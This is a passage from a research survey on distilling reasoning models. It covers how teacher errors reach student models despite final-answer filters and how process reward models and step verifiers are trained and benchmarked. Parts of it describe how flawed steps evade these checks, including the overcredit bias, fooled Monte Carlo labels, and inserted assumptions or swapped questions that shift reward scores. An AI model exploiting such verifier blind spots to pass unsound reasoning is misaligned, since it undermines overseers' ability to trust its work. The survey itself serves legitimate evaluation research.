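| MARCO (web searches) | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 26.3% | 20.3% | 60.4% | 6.9% |
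| MARCO | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 33.7% | 28.9% | 59.9% | 20.0% |
| bAbI (short stories) | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 94.4% | 95.2% | 60.6% | 17.8% |
| bAbI | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 94.4% | 86.2% | 61.7% | 3.5% |

Training on wrong traces made the first step much worse in all seven comparisons, but answer accuracy improved in three of them. On CoTemp QA, the Qwen3 student that had learned false reasoning had the higher answer accuracy, so a final-answer check would select it over the other Qwen3 student.

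The second step gave a less clear result. On MARCO, both students trained on wrong facts quoted the right fact more often than those trained on right facts, which is hard to explain if students simply copy what they see. These tasks also depend little on the trace, since in five of the seven cases a student trained on answers alone beat the one trained on correct traces. An answer check can't be expected to find bad reasoning in a task where the student hardly needs to write out its reasoning.

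### An audit of medical reasoning

The medical study *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* examined conventional distillation, in which the teacher was meant to answer correctly. The teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2, a large general model, and the student was Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. The teacher wrote two traces for each of 10,178 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and the researchers kept only traces with the right answer. When the teacher repeatedly failed a question, they showed it the right option and asked it to reason toward it. Traces produced this way made up 4.3% of the 20,356 used for training.

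Distillation improved the student by the usual measures. On 1,273 test questions, the student's accuracy by majority vote over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, and its confidence better predicted whether it was right.

The researchers then had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge the steps in one trace per question. They gave it the question, the right answer and a single step at a time, so that a convincing overall story could not influence its verdict, and told it to ignore tone and confidence and flag only factual errors. Excluding steps without a clear verdict, it flagged 30.6% of the student's steps before distillation and 50.3% after, compared with 17.3% of the teacher's.

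Looking only at correct answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after distillation, the share of flagged steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. In one of these traces, the distilled student mistook an impaired ability to dilute urine for an impaired ability to concentrate it. Its final answer was still correct because it made the mistake while rejecting an option that was wrong anyway.

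Distillation corrected 159 majority votes and made 40 correct ones wrong. In 123 of the 159 corrections, the right option had already been the student's second most frequent choice, so moving some votes to it was enough. The answers could therefore improve without the student stating the medical facts correctly.

#### How much to trust the judge

The distilled student wrote smoother prose than the original, so the judge might have reacted to style. To test this, the researchers rewrote each version's steps in the other's format. Averaged by question, the rise in flagged steps was 18.6 percentage points after rewriting, compared with 16.1 in the main audit. The rise was 14.2 points when the judge did not see the right answer, and 15.2 when the researchers cut all traces into blocks of equal length.

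Two smaller judge models also flagged more steps after distillation, but they gave no verdict on more than half of the steps. If all of those steps are counted as correct, the increase in flagged steps shrinks to 1.6 points for one judge and 0.25 for the other, so these two judges add little evidence.

The human review is more convincing. Two clinical experts independently judged the same 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. A third of the steps came from the original student, a third from the distilled student and a third from the teacher. After adjustment for the way the researchers had picked the steps, the results were:

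| Reviewer | Original student | Distilled student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician | 22.8% wrong | 35.8% | 4.4% |
| Second clinician | 23.7% | 36.6% | 8.3% |

The clinicians gave the same label to 81.6% of the steps. They estimated the rise at about 13 points, less than the judge's 20 but still large. The direction of the change seems well established, but the exact share of wrong steps is still uncertain and also depends on how much text counts as one step.

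#### Where the effect appears

The researchers repeated the comparison with other students, a weaker teacher and other tests. The accuracy figures marked "vote" come from 64 attempts and the rest from a single attempt.

| Student and test | Right answers, before and after | Flagged steps, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, weaker teacher | 74.7% → 78.8% (vote) | 30.6% → 41.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.9% → 86.8% (vote) | 31.5% → 37.9% |
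| Qwen3 32B | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Qwen3 8B on MedMCQA, another medical test | 59.6% → 59.4% | 32.2% → 49.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3 8B on ARC-Challenge, school science | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |

The last two rows are the exceptions. On ARC-Challenge, explanations are short and closely tied to the answer, and the student had little left to learn. Mistral 7B started out so weak that it seems to have learned some medicine from the teacher's traces, as well as a way of writing. Its improvement is doubtful, though, because the judge labeled 14.9% of its steps uncertain after distillation, compared with only 0.1% before. If all the uncertain steps were wrong, the error rate would have stayed at about 57%.

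#### Most of the rise was probably not copied

Copying cannot be the main explanation, because the teacher had a much smaller share of flagged steps than its student. If the student had reproduced the teacher's reasoning faithfully, its share would have fallen from 30.6% towards 17.3%. The result with the weaker teacher, a Qwen3 14B model, is also evidence against copying as the main explanation. The judge flagged 31.5% of that teacher's own steps in a separate test, yet its student ended up with fewer flagged steps than the stronger teacher's student.

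The researchers think the student learned to write like an expert without knowing enough to get each claim right. This resembles what Tang and Yang saw with their tables of random digits.

The part of the problem that can be linked to the training data comes from traces in which the teacher already knew the answer. When the researchers removed these traces and retrained the student, the rise shrank from 16.0 to 11.8 points on a set of 500 questions. About a quarter of the damage therefore came from 4.3% of the traces, all of which had passed the answer filter. The researchers did not check whether the student repeated the same false statements or just learned to argue in the same way.

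### Traces written toward a known answer

When a teacher model cannot solve a problem, a common remedy is to show it the answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* isolates the effect of doing so. A Qwen3 8B model wrote two sets of traces for the same 935 mathematics problems. For the first set, the researchers gave it only the problem. For the second, they also gave it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. Both sets passed the same answer filter, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on each. They repeated the experiment for programming, using a reference solution as the answer and a set of tests as the filter.

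| Test | Student of traces written without the answer | Student of traces written toward the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade school | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500, competition | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME, olympiad level | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| MBPP+, programming | 68.3% | 58.8% |

The model scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any of this training, so training on the traces written toward the answer made it much worse. Those traces were also shorter, but the student still scored 95.0% after training on the other traces cut to the same length, so length did not cause the drop.

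The prompt's instruction did more harm than the answer it showed. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the result first, the student scored 90.7%, and with two more neutral prompts it scored 93.7% and 94.3%. Most of the harm came from traces that stated the answer within the first fifth of the reasoning. A student trained only on those traces scored 64.2%. Deleting only the line where each trace first gave the answer raised the score to 88.8%.

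The student picked up the habit. On test questions, where it could not see the correct answer, it stated an answer within the first fifth of its reasoning in 48.7% of traces, compared with 36.5% for the other student. It also failed to reach any answer within the length limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student.

The student inherited a way of reasoning, but not necessarily false steps, which the researchers did not count. The timing of an answer check also matters. The training traces passed the check, but the same check on the trained student showed a loss of 16 points. Filtering the traces therefore does not replace testing the student after training.

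However, a final-answer check can catch copied reasoning errors only if the test requires a derivation. The students scored about the same on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. The medical exam is also multiple choice, which may be why the hinted traces could make the student's steps worse there without clearly reducing the number of correct answers.

### A reward for the reasoning

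Mang and colleagues proposed replacing the reward for a right answer with a mark for the whole solution. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro writes a ten-point marking scheme for each problem, which might give points for checking that a divisor isn't zero or for justifying the link between two steps. Gemini then marks a set of sample solutions, and a 4-billion-parameter model learns to predict those marks. The smaller model's scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

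They compared a model trained this way with one trained on right answers alone, giving each 1,024 attempts at every problem in the 2024 AIME competition. The first found at least one right answer with sound reasoning for 62.6% of the problems, and the second for 26.7%. The kinds of flaw also changed:

| Flaw in a solution with a right answer | Trained on right answers | Trained on marks |
|---|---|---|
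| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |

Errors that don't affect the answer became more common. Mang and colleagues attribute this to longer solutions, which give the model more chances to make mistakes. That is probably a good trade for someone who wants sound arguments, but a final-answer check cannot find these additional errors.

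The marks are also imperfect, since 17.6% of the solutions that received all ten points still had a flaw. Gemini wrote the schemes, marked the samples and judged the final results, so an error it tends to accept could pass at every stage. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human experts, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. The experiments did not involve a faulty teacher, so they don't show how well such a reward would stop inherited errors.

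### When checking the answer is enough

Despite these gaps, the answer check has advantages. Wang and colleagues describe it as efficient, inexpensive and fully automated. It only compares two short strings. By contrast, Mang and colleagues estimate that scoring each step with Gemini would take about 200 calls per problem, for ten solutions of 20 steps each.

Style is also unlikely to affect a final-answer check, because the check doesn't use the reasoning. Style has more effect on models that judge steps. In the medical audit, the rise in wrong steps measured with one of the smaller judges was 14.3 points with an ordinary prompt, but 7.7 points with a prompt to ignore tone and confidence.

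An answer check can catch a wrong step that a step-level check accepts. The program that checks iGSM steps verifies which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them. In one trace, the model used the right six numbers but multiplied them in the wrong pairs. The program accepted every step, but the final answer was 22 instead of 20. On problems with 23 operations, 109 traces passed the program's check but had a wrong final answer.

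A final-answer check's false alarms come mostly from formatting and are usually easy to fix. In a mathematics test by the medical researchers, a strict program marked many right answers wrong because the model had put the number in bold. A more flexible program fixed this.

A final-answer check measures what people care about if they use only the answer and the test questions resemble the ones they will ask. For them, a student that chooses the right option for a partly false reason is no worse than one that reasons well. The reasoning also matters when a doctor reads the explanation, a monitor relies on it, or a developer trains another model on the student's traces.

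## How step-level verifiers are trained and how well they find errors

Anyone who relies on the reasoning itself needs to have the steps checked. A program can do this for artificial problems such as iGSM. For ordinary mathematics, the checker is usually a person or a trained model, and which steps a trained model accepts depends on the labels used to train it.

### Where step labels come from

Human step labels are slow to produce and can be incomplete. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 52 annotators grade 200 solutions to olympiad problems step by step. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took 63. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that PRM800K, the set of step labels from Lightman and colleagues, leaves all steps after the first wrong one unlabeled.

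A large model can judge the steps instead. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as distilling the large model's ability to find errors into a smaller PRM. According to *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025), the judge's ability also limits the PRM. If the judge accepts a false rule, the PRM trains on labels that mark the rule as correct. This is a particular worry when the judge and teacher belong to the same model family.

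Monte Carlo estimation needs no judge, only a problem with a known answer. A model called the completer continues the solution N times from the end of a given step. If M of these continuations reach the right answer, the step's label is

soft version: M/N

hard version: 1 if M is at least 1, otherwise 0.

Under the hard version, a step counts as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. Ding and colleagues use eight continuations per step, so a ten-step solution can require 80.

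### How a wrong step earns a good label

Suppose a solution to 16/64 begins by canceling the 6s. This leaves 1/4, which is the right answer, so every continuation gives the right answer too. The wrong step therefore gets the best possible label in both versions. The table compares this with three other invented cases, each with eight continuations.

| Step | What the completer does next | Right answers | Soft label | Hard label | Is the step sound? |
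|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/64: strike the 6s | Writes 1/4 | 8 of 8 | 1 | Correct | No |
| 12/24: strike the 2s | Writes 1/4 | 0 of 8 | 0 | Wrong | No |
| 12/24: strike the 2s | Notices the mistake three times and starts again | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | Correct | No |
| 12/24: note that both numbers are even | Strikes the 2s | 0 of 8 | 0 | Wrong | Yes |

In the first row, the label is wrong in the same way as the final-answer check, and a PRM trained on it can learn the same error, depending on the training problems. On a broad range of fractions, most labels for digit-striking would be 0, so the PRM might learn that the move is wrong. But an error that seldom changes the answer would get a good label almost every time.

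The third row shows that a strong completer can recover from a wrong step, so the error is missed. In the fourth row, the completer is too weak, and a sound step is marked wrong because of a later mistake.

### How often the labels are wrong

Ding and colleagues checked whether Monte Carlo labels put the first error in the same place as the human labels in ProcessBench. The Monte Carlo labels were wrong for 56.2% of the data when the completer was Llama 3.1 8B and for 51.8% when it was Qwen2.5-Math 7B. Labels that placed the error too early were concentrated on questions that were hard for the completer. The Qwen labels also tended to place the error too late on questions that were easy for the model, where it could recover from a bad step.

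Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, tested the hard version on individual steps from PRM800K. Depending on which of seven completers was used, the labels matched human judgments on 61% to 66.5% of steps. The largest completer, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63.1%, lower than the 65.5% reached by a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

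Both groups propose fixes. Ding and colleagues measure how often the completer solves each question from scratch and keep only the questions it solves often. They then divide each step's soft label by that success rate, capping the result at 1. If the completer solves a question 50% of the time from scratch and 40% of the time after a certain step, that step's label becomes 0.8. They use the adjusted labels only near the first step from which every continuation fails, because the true error often lies slightly before it. They count steps before that range as correct. These changes reduced the share of wrong labels to 19.1% for Llama and 29.4% for Qwen.

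The repair does not help with the 16/64 trace. To save computation, Ding and colleagues treat every step of a solution to such questions as correct if the final answer is right, without running continuations from those steps. They acknowledge that Monte Carlo estimation cannot find errors inside these solutions.

Xie and colleagues address cases where the completer recovers from a mistake. A judging model reads each successful continuation and discounts it if a later step explicitly reverses the step under test. In the table's third row, this would reduce the successes from three to none and correct the label. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreement with the human labels rose to between 66.7% and 69.3%, so nearly a third of the labels were still wrong. The filter also misses continuations that build on the wrong step and still reach the right answer, because they contain no reversal to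 detect.

Their second repair corrects labels during training. After a first round, the PRM scores its own training steps, and wherever its score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, the score replaces the label. Training then repeats with a smaller threshold. This can fix scattered mistakes, but if the PRM has already learned to accept a false rule, its scores will match the bad labels and won't replace them.

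### What a step's score means

A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels learns to predict the chance that the completer will still reach the right answer, while one trained on human judgments learns to predict whether the step is true and follows from what came before. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, object that the Monte Carlo-trained PRM's score depends on what happens after the step, which makes the actual error hard to locate.

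A step's success rate and its validity can differ widely. Striking the 6s in 16/64 is invalid but has a success rate of 100%, while a valid first step in a very hard problem may have a success rate near zero. Success scores are useful for choosing which attempt to continue, but someone looking for inherited errors needs to know whether each step is valid. Both kinds of model are called PRMs, so an auditor has to find out how the developers labeled the training steps. Developers have fewer labeling options for proofs, because Monte Carlo estimation needs a final answer to compare.

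Verifiers also differ in what they produce. A scoring PRM reads the trace once and gives each step a number. A generative verifier writes a critique before giving its verdict, so a person can check whether it rejected a step for the right reason. Writing the critique takes time: Ding and colleagues measured 44 solutions per second for their 7-billion-parameter PRM and 0.5 for a reasoning model of the same size that wrote out its analysis. A scoring PRM is therefore more practical for screening many traces, while a critique is more helpful for working out which rule a student has learned.

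### Turning step scores into a verdict

A PRM scores each step of a trace, so the user has to combine the scores into one decision. Common rules use the lowest score, the product, the average or the last score, and the choice of rule can change whether the trace is accepted.

Xie and colleagues report two of their PRMs' scores for two traces. The first trace is a base 3 subtraction with every value correct. The PRM trained on unrepaired Monte Carlo labels scored its steps 92.6, 90.8, 40.3, 67.4, 69.7 and 91.3 out of 100. The second trace is an attempt to find the largest prime factor of 10101, and one step wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime. The same PRM scored that step 88.9. The table applies each rule to both traces, treating scores as percentages and accepting a trace at 50 or above.

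| Rule | Sound trace, unrepaired labels | Wrong trace, unrepaired labels | Sound trace, repaired labels | Wrong trace, repaired labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 40.3, reject | 58.9, accept | 89.1, accept | 26.9, reject |
| Product | 14.5, reject | 21.6, reject | 62.4, accept | 0.9, reject |
| Average | 75.4, accept | 81.6, accept | 92.5, accept | 58.6, accept |
| Last score | 91.3, accept | 58.9, accept | 94.6, accept | 26.9, reject |

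With unrepaired labels, no rule gets both traces right, and the lowest-score rule gets both wrong. With repaired labels, only the average fails, because the good early steps offset the bad later ones. Xie and colleagues chose these traces to illustrate their method, so the table shows how the rules work but gives little evidence of how often each fails.

Jia and colleagues argue for using the lowest step score as the score for the whole trace, because a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. That suits an audit, but one mistakenly low score is enough to reject a sound trace. Multiplying the step scores has the same weakness and also penalizes longer traces. A trace of 60 steps, each scored at 97%, has a product of only 16%.

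Relying on a PRM's last score carries a different risk, because it can turn a step-level check back into a prediction of the final answer. Once a trace has stated its answer, there is nothing left to continue, so the Monte Carlo label records only whether that answer is right. For that step, the PRM learns the same task as an outcome reward model.

Something similar happened when Jia and colleagues tried to train a PRM from final answers alone. They assumed that a trace with a right answer has no wrong steps and a trace with a wrong answer has at least one, and they used the highest error probability of any step as the prediction for the whole trace. The PRM soon gave meaningful predictions only at the end of the trace. They fixed this by replacing the maximum with a weighted average that gives every step some weight and gives more to steps with a higher error probability. The training signal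 still treats the 16/64 trace as free of errors because its final answer is right.

The rule seems to matter less for choosing among attempts. When Ding and colleagues used one of their PRMs to pick the best of eight solutions, the chosen answer was right 70.1% of the time with the lowest-score rule and 68.9% with the last-score rule. For another PRM, the figures were 69.1% and 69.3%. Like the results from Lightman and colleagues, though, these figures measure only whether the final answer was right.

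### ProcessBench and the F1 score

ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024, was for a while the main test of step-level verifiers. It has 3,400 solutions from grade-school to olympiad level. If a is the share of wrong solutions in which a verifier locates the first error, and b the share of sound ones it accepts, then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

F1 is the harmonic mean of the percentage of sound solutions a verifier accepts and the percentage of errors it locates. It stays low if either number is low, and a verifier that accepts everything scores zero. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, prompted to act as a critic, accepted every sound grade-school solution but located only 15.5% of the errors. The plain average of these two numbers is about 58%, but the F1 is 26.8.

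Ding and colleagues compiled figures that let us compare label sources. All four verifiers below are PRMs built on 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models. Omni-MATH is the hardest part of ProcessBench.

| Training labels | Grade school: errors located | Grade school: sound accepted | Omni-MATH: errors located | Omni-MATH: sound accepted | Average F1, all parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (445,000 solutions) | 46.4% | 95.9% | 4.0% | 95.0% | 28.9 |
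| Monte Carlo, repaired by Ding and colleagues (197,000) | 72.9% | 90.7% | 37.8% | 53.1% | 59.1 |
| Human, from PRM800K (264,000) | 53.1% | 95.3% | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo and a judging model (1.5 million) | 72.0% | 96.4% | 55.2% | 83.0% | 73.5 |

The comparison is rough because the training sets differ in size and content. The verifier trained on plain Monte Carlo labels located only one error in 25 on the hardest problems. Repairing the labels helped a great deal, and the PRM trained on them has a slightly higher F1 than the one trained on human labels. But it also rejects nearly half of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, a false-alarm rate that an auditor would not expect from F1 alone.

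The best PRM in the table was trained only on examples where Monte Carlo estimation and a large judging model agreed on the label. This protects against labeling mistakes that only one of them makes, but it would not catch the error in the 16/64 trace if the judge also accepts striking out the shared digit.

Xie and colleagues used the same 128,000 training solutions to test each of their repairs. Average F1 was 30.4 with the original Monte Carlo labels, 44.3 after the judge discounted continuations that reversed a step, and 57.4 after the PRM also revised its own labels.

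Accuracy also varied by type of error. In a small sample of 60 errors, the PRM from Ding and colleagues was right on 15 of 20 calculation errors, 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual errors. The figure for conceptual errors is the most relevant here because digit-canceling is a misunderstanding of how fractions work.

ProcessBench no longer separates strong verifiers well. In December 2025, Wu and colleagues reported that, with a majority vote over eight judgments, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b correctly judged whether a solution contained an error 96.2% of the time. It identified the exact step with the error, or correctly reported no error, 84.7% of the time. Wu and colleagues attribute the high scores to the age of the solutions, which come from models that did not reason at length and made fairly elementary mistakes.

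### Harder tests

Hard2Verify, from October 2025, uses recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended response. The solutions come from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Annotators graded all 1,860 steps and marked 780 as wrong. They counted a step as correct only if it was true, properly justified and did not rely on an earlier error.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers. Some of their results on individual steps were:

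| Verifier | Sound steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.5% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% |

Most of these verifiers rarely reject a correct step, but they differ widely in how many wrong steps they catch, and the weak ones accept almost every step. Llama classifies about 61% of all steps correctly but misses 90% of the wrong ones, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how many errors a verifier misses.

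PRMs score much lower on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench. On finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify has harder problems and subtler mistakes, but its strict standard probably also contributes, since a PRM that learned to spot false statements may not flag a true one that lacks justification.

Generative verifiers can improve by reasoning for longer. On the step-level task, gpt-oss-120b's F1 rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgments from the smaller gpt-oss-20b barely helped. Results also depend on what the verifier is asked to do. GPT-5's F1 rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and took the first step marked wrong, instead of asking directly for the first error. The same change made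 some weaker models worse.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives newer models a still harder test. It collects 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, which experts judged. The experts read each proof to the end to avoid missing later errors after finding an early one, and they distinguished fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix.

The results date from mid-2026. The last column counts a rejection only if the verifier's explanation also agreed with the experts' explanation. A separate model compared the explanations, and its judgments matched those of human assessors 96.7% of the time.

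| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest F1 when explanations count, at 65.1. In the last two columns, GPT-5.5 rejects nearly three quarters of the invalid proofs but gives a satisfactory reason for only 55%, so an auditor who trusted its explanations could look for the wrong inherited rule.

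Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a verifier's repeated verdicts disagreed and removed those that were easy to judge, so these percentages are not estimates for ordinary proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected valid proofs 95 times, and 94 of those rejections were too strict, such as treating a conventional omission as a serious error. Some of these objections might be reasonable under the stricter rules of Hard2Verify.

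Specialized training helped considerably. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier on expert annotations and rewarded it for sound explanations as well as correct verdicts. Adding difficult proofs, most of them invalid, to the training data made the verifier reject too many valid proofs; it accepted only 56.8% of them. Adding repaired, valid proofs raised this to 81.4%, and the verifier rejected 77.0% of invalid proofs. On the same 94 test proofs, GPT-5.5 accepted 63.2% of the valid ones and rejected 80.0% of the invalid ones.

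They then ran the trained verifier eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if every run accepted it. The share of invalid proofs rejected rose to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell slightly, to 79.4%. If the runs made independent mistakes and all proofs were equally hard, eight runs would catch practically every invalid proof. The gain was much smaller, which means that the runs tend to miss the same errors and that repeating a verifier does not solve this problem.

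### Traces that correct their own mistakes

Reasoning models often try an idea, find a mistake and start again. This is a problem for a verifier trained to treat everything after the first error as wrong. If a student cancels the 2s in 12/24 to get 1/4, notices that this is too small and then divides correctly to get 1/2, the final argument is sound even though the trace contains a false step.

In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested PRMs with seven language models. The PRMs improved the results of ordinary mathematics models but did not help reasoning models, and sometimes made their results worse. The researchers also found that 80% of the features they analyzed in one widely used PRM responded to formatting, such as spacing and punctuation, rather than to mathematical content. A long trace full of hesitations looks quite different from the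 tidy solutions that such PRMs were trained on, which may explain why the PRMs' scores are unreliable.

One solution is to let a PRM's score recover. Gan and colleagues estimate two probabilities for each step: a break probability α that the step spoils a sound argument, and a repair probability β that it fixes an unsound one. If p is the probability that the argument was sound before the step, then afterwards it is

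p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β.

Suppose p is 1 when the student strikes the 2s, and α is 0.9 for this step. The score falls to 0.1. If the later correction has β = 0.8 and α = 0.05, the score climbs back to about 0.82. Judging the trace by its last score would then lead to accepting it, while judging it by its lowest score would lead to rejecting it. Both verdicts are defensible, because the final argument is sound but the student did use the false rule. An auditor looking for inherited errors should therefore keep the low score for that step, even if the trace recovers.

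The method trains on human step labels for some traces and only a final-answer label for others. When the final answer is right, training pushes the model to predict fewer breaks and more repairs in the steps. For the 16/64 trace, this would push it towards treating striking digits as harmless. Gan and colleagues reduce this risk by using solutions that a judging model has already filtered.

Wu and colleagues take a different approach, outcome-based process verification (OPV). A language model first rewrites the long trace as a short solution, keeping the steps that lead to the answer and dropping repetitions and abandoned attempts. A 32-billion-parameter verifier then reads the short solution, identifies the first wrong step and explains the error. Short solutions are easier for people to grade, which allowed Wu and colleagues to collect more than 40,000 expert annotations. They focused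 the annotation on solutions where the verifier's repeated judgments disagreed.

On a test of 2,200 such solutions, without access to reference answers, OPV correctly judged whether there was an error in 83.1% of cases and identified the exact step, or correctly reported no error, in 71.9%. The much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview scored 75.2% and 61.0%, but OPV had the advantage of training on data from the same collection. On ProcessBench, gpt-oss-120b did slightly better than OPV.

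Wu and colleagues also ran OPV on 674,000 mathematical traces in a public set distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for training student models. All of these traces had passed a final-answer filter. They ran the verifier eight times on each trace and flagged the traces in which at least six runs reported an error, about 53,700 in total. Human reviewers examined 50 of the flagged traces and confirmed the reported error in 44. This suggests that at least 7% of the traces contain a reasoning error, and probably more, since the estimate leaves out errors that OPV missed. The check did not measure how many of these errors a student would copy.

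Summarizing caused two of the six mistaken flags by leaving gaps in sound arguments. To save money on this large check, Wu and colleagues used the summaries already attached to the traces. They recommend writing new ones when precision matters.

A summary can also hide errors, because the model that writes it might silently correct a false step or leave out an abandoned attempt that contained one. This does no harm if the auditor only wants to know whether the final argument holds. But a student in ordinary distillation trains on the whole trace, including abandoned attempts, so an auditor looking for inherited errors should also check the parts that the summary leaves out.

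## Why plausible but wrong steps pass

On Hard2Verify, most verifiers accepted wrong steps far more often than they rejected correct ones. This can have several causes, which let different kinds of error through.

### Few wrong steps in the training data

PRMs usually train on many more correct steps than wrong ones. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, found that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, although only 14.2% of whole traces are. One wrong step makes a trace wrong, and several correct steps often come before it.

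PRMs are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which treats each step as a separate yes-or-no question. If a step's features give no evidence of whether it is correct, the score that minimizes this loss is the share of correct steps in the training data, here about 73%. A user who accepts every step scored above 50% would therefore accept this one. The score falls below 50% only if the step has features more than 2.7 times as common among wrong steps as among correct ones (0.731/0.269). A subtle error looks much like a correct step, so it rarely has such features.

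Agrawal and colleagues use the term "overcredit bias" for the tendency to score wrong steps too highly. They measured it on a test from *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), for which GPT-4o added errors to correct solutions from PRM800K.

| Verifier | Output | Sound steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | Scores | 95.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Scores | 95.4% | 69.3% |
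| ThinkPRM-7B | Written reasoning | 83.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | Written reasoning | 82.9% | 41.8% |
| GenPRM-7B | Written reasoning | 52.3% | 26.1% |

GenPRM-7B does not have this bias, but it rejects nearly half of the sound steps. The verifiers differ in many ways besides the balance of their training data, so the table alone does not show what causes the bias.

An experiment with a remedy, called PRISM, gives better evidence. PRISM trains on pairs of possible next steps that follow the same text, one sound and one wrong. If the PRM scores them r₊ and r₋, the loss is

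−log σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

Every pair contains a right and a wrong next step, so the PRM can't reduce this loss by scoring everything highly. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. Agrawal and colleagues made more by using later steps from the same trace as wrong next steps. For example, stating the root of a quadratic equation is a wrong next step if the trace doesn't yet include the work needed to find it. They then discarded pairs in which the PRM already scored the wrong step higher, and trained on the rest from easy to hard.

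| Further training of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Sound steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 69.3% |
| Ordinary loss, 132,000 examples | 94.0% | 67.0% |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 92.4% | 61.1% |
| PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 87.3% | 47.1% |

The extra data helped little when used with the ordinary loss, so the comparison between steps seems to matter more. But PRISM still accepts nearly half of the wrong steps, and it rejects more of the sound ones. Its F1 on ProcessBench hardly changed on grade-school problems (81.8 to 82.4) and fell on olympiad problems (66.7 to 64.8). Most of the added wrong examples are steps that come too early, so they may help a PRM catch an answer given without derivation, but they don't train it to reject the invalid step of striking out digits.

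Agrawal and colleagues also explain why missed errors are costlier than false alarms when a verifier picks one of many attempts. Suppose a share p of the attempts is sound, and the verifier accepts all of these and a share α of the others. As the number of attempts grows, the chance of picking a sound one approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

If p and α are both 0.5, this is 67%, and more attempts can't raise it. A verifier whose only errors are false alarms needs more attempts but eventually accepts a sound one.

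### Fluent text with broken logic

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how controlled changes to a trace or its question affected the scores two PRMs gave it. Some changes altered only the wording. Others paired the trace with the wrong question or inserted an unjustified assumption, such as "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20". The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

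| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the steps shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Add an invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

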